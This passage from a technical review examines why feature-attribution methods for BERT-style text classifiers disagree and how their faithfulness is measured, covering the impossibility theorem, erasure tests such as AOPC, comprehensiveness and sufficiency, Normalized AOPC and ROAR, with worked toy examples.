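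Kendall's τ also gives unimportant words as much weight as important ones. Suppose two methods rank the same two tokens first and second in a 20-token sentence and order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 token pairs, the 37 that involve a top token are in the same order under both methods. The other 153 cancel out on average, so the expected τ is 37/190, or about 0.19, though the two heat maps might look almost the same to a reader. Neely and colleagues show a similar case from SST-2, in which nearly all the methods highlight *technically* but the mean τ is 0.01.

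### Five medical abstracts

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues compared only the top tokens. They used DeBERTa-v3 to sort medical abstracts into five disease categories without training it on them. The model judged how well each abstract supported written descriptions of each category. They then took the 20 highest-scored tokens from SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and gradient-scaled attention, and compared each pair of lists with the Jaccard index:

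J = (tokens in both lists) / (tokens in either list).

The mean Jaccard index (J) over all pairs and categories was 0.27. If two lists of 20 different tokens share m tokens, they contain 40 − m different tokens in total, so J = m/(40 − m). An index of 0.27 corresponds to about 8 or 9 shared tokens. This conversion is approximate because some reported values are impossible for two lists of that length. Merging repeated words probably made some lists shorter.

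This is well above chance. The paper gives no text lengths, but if an abstract has 250 tokens, two random lists of 20 share 20 × 20/250 = 1.6 tokens on average, for an index of about 0.04. A stricter comparison assumes that every method avoids words such as *the* and *of*. If that leaves 80 candidates, random lists share 5 tokens on average, for an index of about 0.14.

The index was highest for the abstract on tumours (0.33, or about 10 shared tokens) and lowest for the abstract in the vague category "general pathological conditions" (0.17, or about 6). All five methods selected *metastatic* for the tumour abstract, but no token appeared in all five lists for the general one. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that the methods agree more where the model is more accurate. Its accuracy was 86% for tumours and 6% for the general category.

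That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the comparison used only five abstracts, one per category. The accuracy figures come from 1,000 abstracts per category, but each agreement figure comes from a single abstract that the model classified correctly. The model got only 6% of abstracts right in the general category, so the one used there is not typical. The study also reports that related methods agree more, such as SHAP and LIME with a mean of 0.31, but agreement between those two ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across the five abstracts.

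### Each method fits a different neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of why methods disagree. They show that eight common methods all approximate the model with a linear function g near the input x₀. Each method minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

the average of an error ℓ over random changes ξ to the input. The methods differ in which changes they consider and in how they define the error. The plain gradient considers only tiny changes, and SmoothGrad larger random ones. IG considers scaled copies of the input between zero and full size. All three match the slopes of f. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP instead remove words and match the outputs. DeepLift does not fit the scheme.

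For *not bad*, each set of scores gives a linear function once it has an intercept. Comparing these functions with the classifier shows where each explanation is accurate:

| | Empty text | *not* | *bad* | *not bad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Occlusion: 3a + 2b − 4 | −4 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley values: a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights: a − 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

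Occlusion is exact for the full phrase and each single word, but off by 4 for the empty text. Shapley values are exact for the full phrase and the empty text, but off by 2 for each single word. LIME is off by 1 for all of these texts.

No linear function can have a smaller maximum error across the four texts than LIME. For any linear function, the outputs for the empty text and the full phrase, minus the outputs for the two single words, add up to 0. For the classifier, the same sum is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The sizes of the linear function's four errors must therefore total at least 4, so at least one error is 1 or more. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any function of its type can achieve.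 The theorem sets no meaningful limit when the model itself is linear, because a single explanation can then be exact everywhere.

In Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju's experiments on tables of health and credit data, occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, IG and gradient × input did best when the test set features to zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added small random changes. Neither test suits text very well, because swapping one word for another is neither a small change nor a removal. Han and colleagues advise designing new methods for such discrete inputs. The language-model replacements described earlier are a step toward such methods.

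Sarpong and Commey trace disagreement to a similar but longer list of choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing relevance through the network. A fair comparison of two methods should hold as many of these constant as possible. For example, if IG starts from [PAD] and occlusion inserts [MASK], their scores may differ only because they use different replacement tokens.

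### The impossibility theorem

A score of 0 for *bad* would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the classifier depends on that word. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs.
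- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

IG and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the features vary continuously, that some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough. Moderately sized neural networks meet the last condition.

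Suppose a user must decide from a feature's score whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases slightly. The user has a lowest success rate across all models whose output rises, and another across all models whose output falls. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 1, which is the total that tossing a coin achieves. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same".

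A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three functions:

f₁(x) = 0, f₂(x) = x² − x, f₃(x) = x − x².

All three functions equal 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. With a single feature, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0), so every complete method gives a score of 0 for each function. But at x = 1 the first function is flat, the second rises and the third falls. The score depends on the output at a distant baseline, and a model can change there without changing near the input. The proof uses this to construct a model that combines any chosen score with any chosen behaviour near the input.

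Something similar can happen with words, although the theorem doesn't cover words that are either present or absent. The *not bad* classifier f has the same Shapley values, (1, 0), as h(a, b) = a, which ignores *bad*. But deleting *bad* leaves the output of h at 1 and lowers the output of f from 1 to −1, which changes the label. Occlusion distinguishes the two, with scores of (1, 0) for h and (3, 2) for f.

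IG and SHAP satisfy both properties, but the theorem shows that this does not make their scores informative about the model's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately describe it as showing that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that IG scores are random for any particular BERT classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the score and the slope had opposite signs in at least a quarter of cases. They also tested neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, but ran no tests on text. IG and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost all these tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images.

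The gradient reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. Users can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of cases in which any of ten continuous features matters, without false alarms, if the output can't change too abruptly. Questions about words can take far fewer queries. For example, checking whether the label would change without *bad* takes one extra run of the classifier.

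Knowing more about the model also helps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that common explanations give no information beyond the prediction to a user who makes only weak assumptions about the model, but become informative if the user knows the model is simple or robust. In the example, someone who knew that the words did not interact could calculate the output for all four texts from the occlusion scores and the output for the full phrase.

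### Is agreement evidence of faithfulness?

Jain and Wallace treated the weak correlation between attention weights and gradient-based scores as evidence against attention as an explanation. Neely and colleagues object that this assumes a single ideal ranking, when several rankings may be faithful to different aspects of the model. The reference methods would also fail this test, because on DistilBERT the attribution methods agreed less with one another (mean τ of 0.109) than with attention rollout (0.166).

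Agreement can also have causes unrelated to faithfulness. IG and Shapley values both give *bad* a score of 0, but they divide the interaction in the same way, so the second score is not independent evidence that the word is unimportant. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. High agreement in such a model is partly a result of the training objective. The model may also have become easier to explain, but agreement alone does not establish that.

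In 2021, Neely and colleagues recommended evaluating attribution methods with diagnostic tests instead of by their agreement with each other. In 2022, they suggested checking whether explanations match human intuition, possibly alongside such tests. Intuition is a guide only to plausibility, so the earlier advice is better for anyone concerned with faithfulness.

Comparing methods is still useful. If two programs estimate the same quantity, such as Shapley values with the same replacement for missing words, a large difference means that at least one has an error or used too few samples. If methods with different definitions agree, the classifier may be nearly additive around that text. For example, if the interaction in the *not bad* classifier were 0.2 instead of 4, occlusion would give (−0.8, −1.8), Shapley values would be (−0.9, −1.9), and adding each word to an empty text would give (−1,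 −2). A user could treat any of these scores as the effect of a word with little error.

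## Does removing the highlighted words test an explanation?

The most common diagnostic test of an attribution removes the words it scores highest and measures how much the classifier's output changes. If *superbly* was the reason for a positive label, the probability of "positive" should fall without it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the standard version of this erasure test for image classifiers, where they replaced small squares of an image with random pixels. For text, it works as follows:

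1. Score every token for the predicted class and rank the tokens from highest to lowest.
2. Remove the top token, either by deleting it or by putting [MASK] in its place.
3. Run the classifier on the remaining text and record how far the probability of the original class has fallen.
4. Remove the next token and repeat, until none are left or a chosen share is gone.
5. Average the drops over all steps, and then over many texts.

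The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1/K) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without its top k tokens)], for k = 1, …, K.

The perturbation curve plots the output as tokens are removed. If the output falls early and steeply, the area above the curve is large. Some versions also count the full text as step 0 and divide by K + 1, which makes the scores slightly smaller.

Removing tokens in order from highest score to lowest gives the most-relevant-first curve. The reverse order gives the least-relevant-first curve, which should stay flat for as long as possible. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that process documents, computes both curves and a third for random order. It also reports the area between the first two, which is large when a ranking separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

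### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text classifiers, most studies use two measures from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights. Let f be the probability of the predicted class and R the set of highest-scored tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

Suppose the example review has a positive probability of 0.92 and R is *superbly acted*. If the probability falls to 0.30 without these words, comprehensiveness is 0.62. If the probability is 0.97 with only these words, sufficiency is −0.05, because removing *dull* raises the probability. Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

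The result depends on how many tokens R contains, so DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) leaves out the 1% level, and Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, use 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%. So scores from different papers are rarely on the same scale.

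"Sufficiency" also has several meanings:

- Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the drop from 1, so higher is better. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) and *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) do the same.
- *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) then divides the score by that of a random attribution, so values above 1 are better than random.
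- Edin and colleagues remove tokens from the lowest score up and average the drops. Lower is better.
- *DocXEval* starts from an empty input and adds features back from the highest score down. Lower is better here too.

Removing tokens starting with the lowest-ranked produces the same texts as adding them back starting with the highest-ranked, but in opposite order. For example, removing the lowest ten of twelve tokens leaves the top two. Unlike the ERASER version, both procedures also count texts that keep more than half their tokens. The drop is usually small for those texts, which lowers the average.

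### Why random attributions belong in every table

A classifier's confidence usually falls once enough words are missing, whichever words they are. A positive comprehensiveness score is therefore weak evidence on its own. DeYoung and colleagues also scored tokens at random and averaged the results over ten runs. These are some of their results for a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM (FEVER is a dataset of factual claims to check against source texts):

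| | Movie Reviews: comp. | suff. | FEVER: comp. | suff. | e-SNLI: comp. | suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, attention has a sufficiency of 0.122, and random scores do equally well. On e-SNLI, attention is worse than random on sufficiency and only slightly better on comprehensiveness. LIME beats random on all six measures. Samek and colleagues found that gradient-based maps also did worse than random on one of three image datasets, whose images came from outside the collection used to train the classifier.

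On Movie Reviews, random scores have a comprehensiveness of 0.058 but a sufficiency of 0.330, because this version of comprehensiveness removes at most half the tokens, while sufficiency removes at least half. Averaging over every step from the full text to the empty one should give random rankings the same value on both metrics, since deleting ten random tokens is the same as keeping a random selection of the rest. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) averages this way and reports values of 0.218 and 0.212 for random rankings with a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. A large gap between the two values under this averaging would suggest a software error.

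Random attributions can also help evaluate the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) reports how often six measures rated an explanation from LIME, occlusion, gradients or IG as more faithful than a random one. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, and measures based on whether the label flips did worst. The comparison assumes that the real explanations are almost always more faithful. That is doubtful for one of the methods, the mean of the gradient, because it was poor at finding planted words in the tests by Bastings and colleagues.

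A measure that beats random may still be unreliable for comparing two real methods. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of the same prediction for the sentence *A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well*. LIME's explanation ranked last by sufficiency but first by the share of tokens that must be removed before the label flips.

### When two words do the same job

Recall the classifier that outputs 1 for *superb, wonderful film* if at least one of the two adjectives is present. Removing either adjective alone changes nothing, so the first step of an erasure test always gives a drop of 0, however good the explanation. Averaging over all three steps gives these scores:

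| Ranking, highest first | Drops, highest removed first | Comprehensiveness | Drops, lowest removed first | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *superb*, *wonderful*, *film* | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| *superb*, *film*, *wonderful* | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| *film*, *superb*, *wonderful* | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

The correct ranking scores 0.67 on comprehensiveness, the highest score any ranking can get. Sufficiency doesn't penalise the second ranking for placing *film* above *wonderful*, because *superb* alone is enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness does, but no more than it penalises the third ranking for putting the irrelevant word first.

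Carton and colleagues describe a comment from a Wikipedia dataset that contained two personal attacks, only one of which annotators had marked. On their reversed scale, the marked words had a perfect sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the other attack was enough for the classifier to make nearly the same prediction. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that an explanation missed a second piece of evidence, even if the words it highlighted were influential.

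Carton and colleagues remove a growing share of the highlighted tokens at random and recompute both measures to tell such cases apart. If sufficiency stays steady while comprehensiveness falls quickly, the highlighted words are probably redundant. If both stay steady, many of the words are probably irrelevant. If sufficiency falls quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, the words seem to work only in combination. Human highlights looked redundant in film reviews and in comments with personal attacks, but interdependent in e-SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate.

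Interactions between words can also make the two measures prefer different explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model of four features. Rescaled so that the full input scores 1, their model gives these outputs when only two features remain:

| Features kept | 1 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
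|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

An explanation that selects features 2 and 3 has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. One that selects features 3 and 4 has scores of 0.70 and 0.95, respectively. The first explanation is better by sufficiency and the second by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators must justify their choice of measure by the claim the explanation is supposed to support. Sufficiency suits the claim that certain words were enough for the decision, and comprehensiveness suits the claim that the decision depended on them.

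### Perfect explanations with different scores

Edin and colleagues show that an explanation's score also depends on the model it explains. Their first two examples add up fixed weights for four features, where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when all four features are present. The features do not interact, so the weights are exactly the right attributions. Yet the erasure test gives different results:

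| | Drops after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, highest first (comprehensiveness) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₂, highest first (comprehensiveness) | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| f₁, lowest first (sufficiency) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂, lowest first (sufficiency) | 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

The second model gets better scores on both measures only because it relies mostly on one feature. Its explanation is no more faithful than the first model's.

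Interactions shift the scores as well. Edin and colleagues' other two examples are

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄),

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Four features can be removed in 24 orders. The lowest, average and highest AOPC over these orders are:

| Model | Lowest | Average (random order) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
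| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 |
| f₃ | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 |
| f₄ | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The best possible ranking for f₃ scores lower than the worst possible ranking for f₄. A random ranking for f₄ also scores higher on average than the exact explanation of f₁.

Dividing by the random score does not solve this problem, because the exact explanations of f₁ and f₂ would then score 1.20 and 1.44. Carton and colleagues instead divide comprehensiveness by the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text, and rescale sufficiency in a similar way. This helps when a classifier favours one class by default. If it gives a full review a probability of 0.92 and an empty one 0.80, removing the highlighted words cannot lower the probability by much more than 0.12, so a drop of 0.06 is about half of the possible drop. But in all four toy models the outputs for the full and the empty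 input differ by exactly 1, so this correction would leave their scores unchanged.

### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve for that model and text:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

The exact explanations of f₁ and f₂ now both have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Scores for random attributions still need reporting. In the toy models, a random ranking gets an average normalised score of 0.5 for f₁ and f₂, 0.33 for f₃ and 0.67 for f₄.

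Finding the exact limits means trying all N! orders in which N tokens can be removed. Twelve tokens already have 479,001,600 orders. The output depends only on which tokens are missing, so a program that stores its results would need to classify only 2¹² = 4,096 different texts, but this number too doubles with each extra token. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which they adapted from Zhou and Shah:

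1. Remove each token in turn and record the drop.
2. Keep the B tokens with the largest drops as the beginnings of B orders.
3. Extend each order with every remaining token, add the new drop to its total, and keep the B orders with the largest totals.
4. Repeat until no tokens remain. The best total, divided by N, is the upper limit.
5. Run the search again, keeping the smallest totals, to find the lower limit.

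With a beam size of B = 5, the numbers of model runs are roughly:

| | Formula | 12 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AOPC | N | 12 | 100 |
| Beam search | BN² | 720 | 50,000 |
| All orders | N! | 479,001,600 | 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

For BERT on a fast GPU, beam search took about one minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. The same limits can be used for every attribution method tested on the same model and texts.

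A small beam can miss the true limit when words are redundant. In f₃, removing any single feature changes nothing, so a search with B = 1 picks its first step arbitrarily. If it starts with x₃, it removes x₄ next for an immediate drop of 0.3, and ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. With B = 4, it keeps all four first steps and finds the correct limit. Edin and colleagues guess that interactions of this kind explain why models trained on AG-News needed a beam size of 1,000, when 5 was enough on the other datasets.

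The tests covered twelve classifiers, based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and five datasets. On Yelp reviews short enough to try every order of word removal, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

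To see how much normalisation matters, they ranked the models for each attribution method, and the methods for each model, before and after rescaling. These are the Kendall correlations between the two rankings on the longer texts, where 1 means an unchanged order:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
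| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The order of the models changed more than the order of the methods in nine of ten comparisons. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI. The effect was largest for sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2 and for comprehensiveness on AG-News. The AG-News figure is less certain because only three of the classifiers were trained on that dataset, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

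The methods' order is stable because, for one model and one text, normalisation subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number, which can't change their order. The order can change only when scores are averaged over texts, because texts with a narrow range between their limits now count for more. Anyone who compares methods on a single model can usually skip the computationally intensive search.

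A normalised comprehensiveness of 1 means that no other ranking found by the search does better in the erasure test, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Zhou and Shah used the search result itself as an explanation. With a beam size of 100, its comprehensiveness on their sentiment data was 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, and it took slightly less time (4.4 seconds against 4.8). Yet in some of their tests with words known to decide the label, LIME or SHAP found more of those words than the search did. The search also ranks words by their effect in texts with many words missing, and such texts may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

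### Is one model more interpretable than another?

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared unnormalised scores across models. Several proposed training methods or architectures meant to make models more interpretable. If the new model relied on fewer words, as f₂ does, its scores would improve even if its explanations were no more faithful. Relying on fewer words may be desirable, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately, for example by the entropy of the attributions, which is low when a few words have most of the score.

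Carton and colleagues had already warned against such comparisons in 2020, after testing the same human highlights on different models. In five of six datasets, the highlights had worse sufficiency for RoBERTa than for simpler classifiers (logistic regression or random forests), although RoBERTa was the most accurate. Since the highlights were the same, the differences came entirely from the models. Both measures also kept fluctuating after RoBERTa's accuracy had levelled off during training. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random seed.

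The problem affects recent work too. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from five large language models and report that the faithfulness of LIME and KernelSHAP explanations often got worse, sometimes while accuracy stayed the same. Their formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unnormalised, although two team members also worked on Normalized AOPC. Removing layers could change how many words a model relies on, which would change the highest and lowest scores possible on both measures. Some of the reported decline may therefore not be due to worse explanations.

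Normalisation removes this confusion but leaves another. The large gap between DecompX's scores for the BERT and RoBERTa models trained on IMDB, mentioned earlier, remained after normalisation, and the other seven methods showed the same pattern. Edin and colleagues suspect that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as independent words, fit the RoBERTa model less well. If so, its low scores reflect the limits of current methods, and a different method might explain the model better.

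## What if the model has never seen text with words removed?

In an erasure test, any drop in the output is interpreted as lost evidence, but developers usually fine-tune classifiers on complete texts. When such a classifier receives *A [MASK] plot, but [MASK] [MASK].*, its output may change because the input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the texts it was trained on, regardless of which words are missing.

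Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in photographs, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held enough information for most of the correct answers, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input.

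In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal accept that, for a particular trained model, removing the words caused the drop, because nothing else changed. They object that the model's response to the gap doesn't come from anything it learned. For example, if a BERT classifier is trained to label single words as positive or negative, masking the word leaves only [MASK], an input that never occurs in the training data. The output for [MASK] therefore depends largely on the pre-trained weights, the settings and the random seed. Suppose two models trained with different seeds both give *superb* a positive probability of 0.95, but one gives [MASK] 0.90 and the other gives it 0.30. Then *superb* scores 0.05 in the first model and 0.65 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

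### Confident answers to nonsense

Unfamiliar text does not always lower a model's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the prediction stayed the same. On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset behind e-SNLI, this cut the second sentence to 1.5 words on average. In one pair, *Two man is dancing on the street* was reduced to *dancing*, and the model still predicted "contradiction" with a confidence of 0.71. On a reading task, the question *What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?* was reduced to *did*, and confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

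By the formula for sufficiency, *did* would score −0.13, which is better than keeping the whole question. Yet with such remnants, people's accuracy on SNLI pairs labelled "entailment" fell from 76% to 28%, and they found the remnants about as informative as randomly chosen words. A good sufficiency score can therefore come from a model's overconfidence on fragments. These models were older than BERT, but Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found similar behaviour in BERT and RoBERTa.

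In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier rated the phrase *The beautiful images and solemn words* 99.1% positive. Replacing *beautiful*, *images* and *solemn* with [UNK], in the order given by IG, lowered the rating to 71.7%. Replacing two more words brought it back up to 94.8%, although only *words* was left. The label never changed, so a test based on when the label flips would give this explanation the worst possible score, even though its top-ranked words were sensible choices.

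Crothers and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the share of tokens they had to replace before the label changed, so a text whose label never changes scores 0. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7), but BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so keeping the label was arguably the better behaviour.

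Crothers and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors for intact and masked texts. On all four datasets, masking more tokens moved the vectors further from those of the original texts. They conclude that these scores can be used to compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of different models. Normalized AOPC, the rescaling described earlier, would correct for the different ranges of the scores, but the masked texts would still be just as unfamiliar to the models.

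The choice of replacement for removed tokens helps a little, but changing the model's training makes a much larger difference. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers kept. The two best methods were inserting [MASK] and hiding the token from the attention heads. For BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than [MASK] did.

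### ROAR: remove the words and train again

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damaged inputs familiar by training on them. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works like this:

1. Train a classifier and compute attributions for every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10% of each example with an uninformative value, in both sets.
3. Train a new classifier on the damaged training set and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set.
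4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the accuracies with those after random removal.

If an attribution method finds the informative parts of the input, removing the parts it ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than removing parts at random. Hooker and colleagues tested artificial data with four informative features out of 16, removing the 12 useless features first. Accuracy soon fell when they didn't retrain the model, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

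ROAR is much less reliable when several words carry the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If *great* is removed, the model can still use *liked* to classify the review as positive.

To see how badly this can mislead, imagine that all reviews have ten tokens. Positive ones contain *great* and *liked*, negative ones contain *awful* and *hated*, and the other eight tokens are uninformative. The original classifier relies on *great* and *awful*, gives slight weight to the uninformative tokens, and ignores *liked* and *hated* completely. A correct attribution therefore ranks *great* first and *liked* last. ROAR masks *great*, and the retrained classifier simply learns to use *liked*. These are the resulting accuracies, assuming that a retrained classifier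 is always right when it can see either cue and guesses otherwise:

| Tokens masked | Random | ROAR, correct attribution | Recursive ROAR, correct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 99% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 89% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 69% | 100% | 50% |

Under ROAR, the correct explanation looks worse than random scores because it leaves the second cue in place until the very end. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that unchanged accuracy can mean either a poor explanation or redundant inputs.

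Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR, a version that computes new attributions after each retraining. In the example, the second classifier relies on *liked* and *hated*, so a faithful method now ranks those words first. The next round masks them, and accuracy falls to chance. With real texts, they mask another 10% of the tokens in each round. Redundant words within the same 10% can still be missed, but masking one token at a time would require far more training.

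They summarise the curve in one number, the relative area between curves (RACU):

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked).

Random attributions score 0%, and a method that removed all useful information immediately would score 100%. In the ten-token example, the correct attribution scores −39% under ROAR and 78% under Recursive ROAR.

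The results for RoBERTa depended on the task. The bAbI tasks below are artificial stories with questions whose answers require one, two or three sentences of the story:

| RACU, % | Gradient | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

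IG was best on the reviews and SNLI but worst on all three artificial tasks. Redundancy also mattered in practice, since the plain gradient beat random scores on long hospital records labelled for diabetes only in the recursive version.

### What retraining costs

Both versions need attributions for the whole training set, and Recursive ROAR recomputes them every round. For RoBERTa on IMDB, Madsen and colleagues report running times of 10 minutes with the gradient and 2 hours 10 minutes with IG. They consider the test infeasible for SHAP.

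The masks can also leak the label. Researchers usually compute the scores for the correct class, so *bad* may disappear from negative reviews but stay in positive ones such as *not bad at all*. A retrained classifier can then learn that any surviving *bad* means "positive". With RoBERTa on bAbI-3, accuracy rose slightly at 60% masking, which shouldn't happen if masking only destroys information. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is but never more. They can still distort a ranking if one method leaks more than another. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further bias in ROAR, towards blurry attributions. The term comes from image maps, and the nearest equivalent in text would be scores that spread over neighbouring words.

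The most serious limitation is that retraining produces a different model. ROAR takes its attributions from the original classifier but measures the accuracy of retrained classifiers, which may solve the task differently, as the switch from *great* to *liked* shows. After the first round of Recursive ROAR, the attributions also come from retrained classifiers. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates a method for a type of model on a task, not for one trained model. A bank that used the test to check the explanations of the classifier it already runs would learn only what to expect from similar classifiers.

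### Masked fine-tuning

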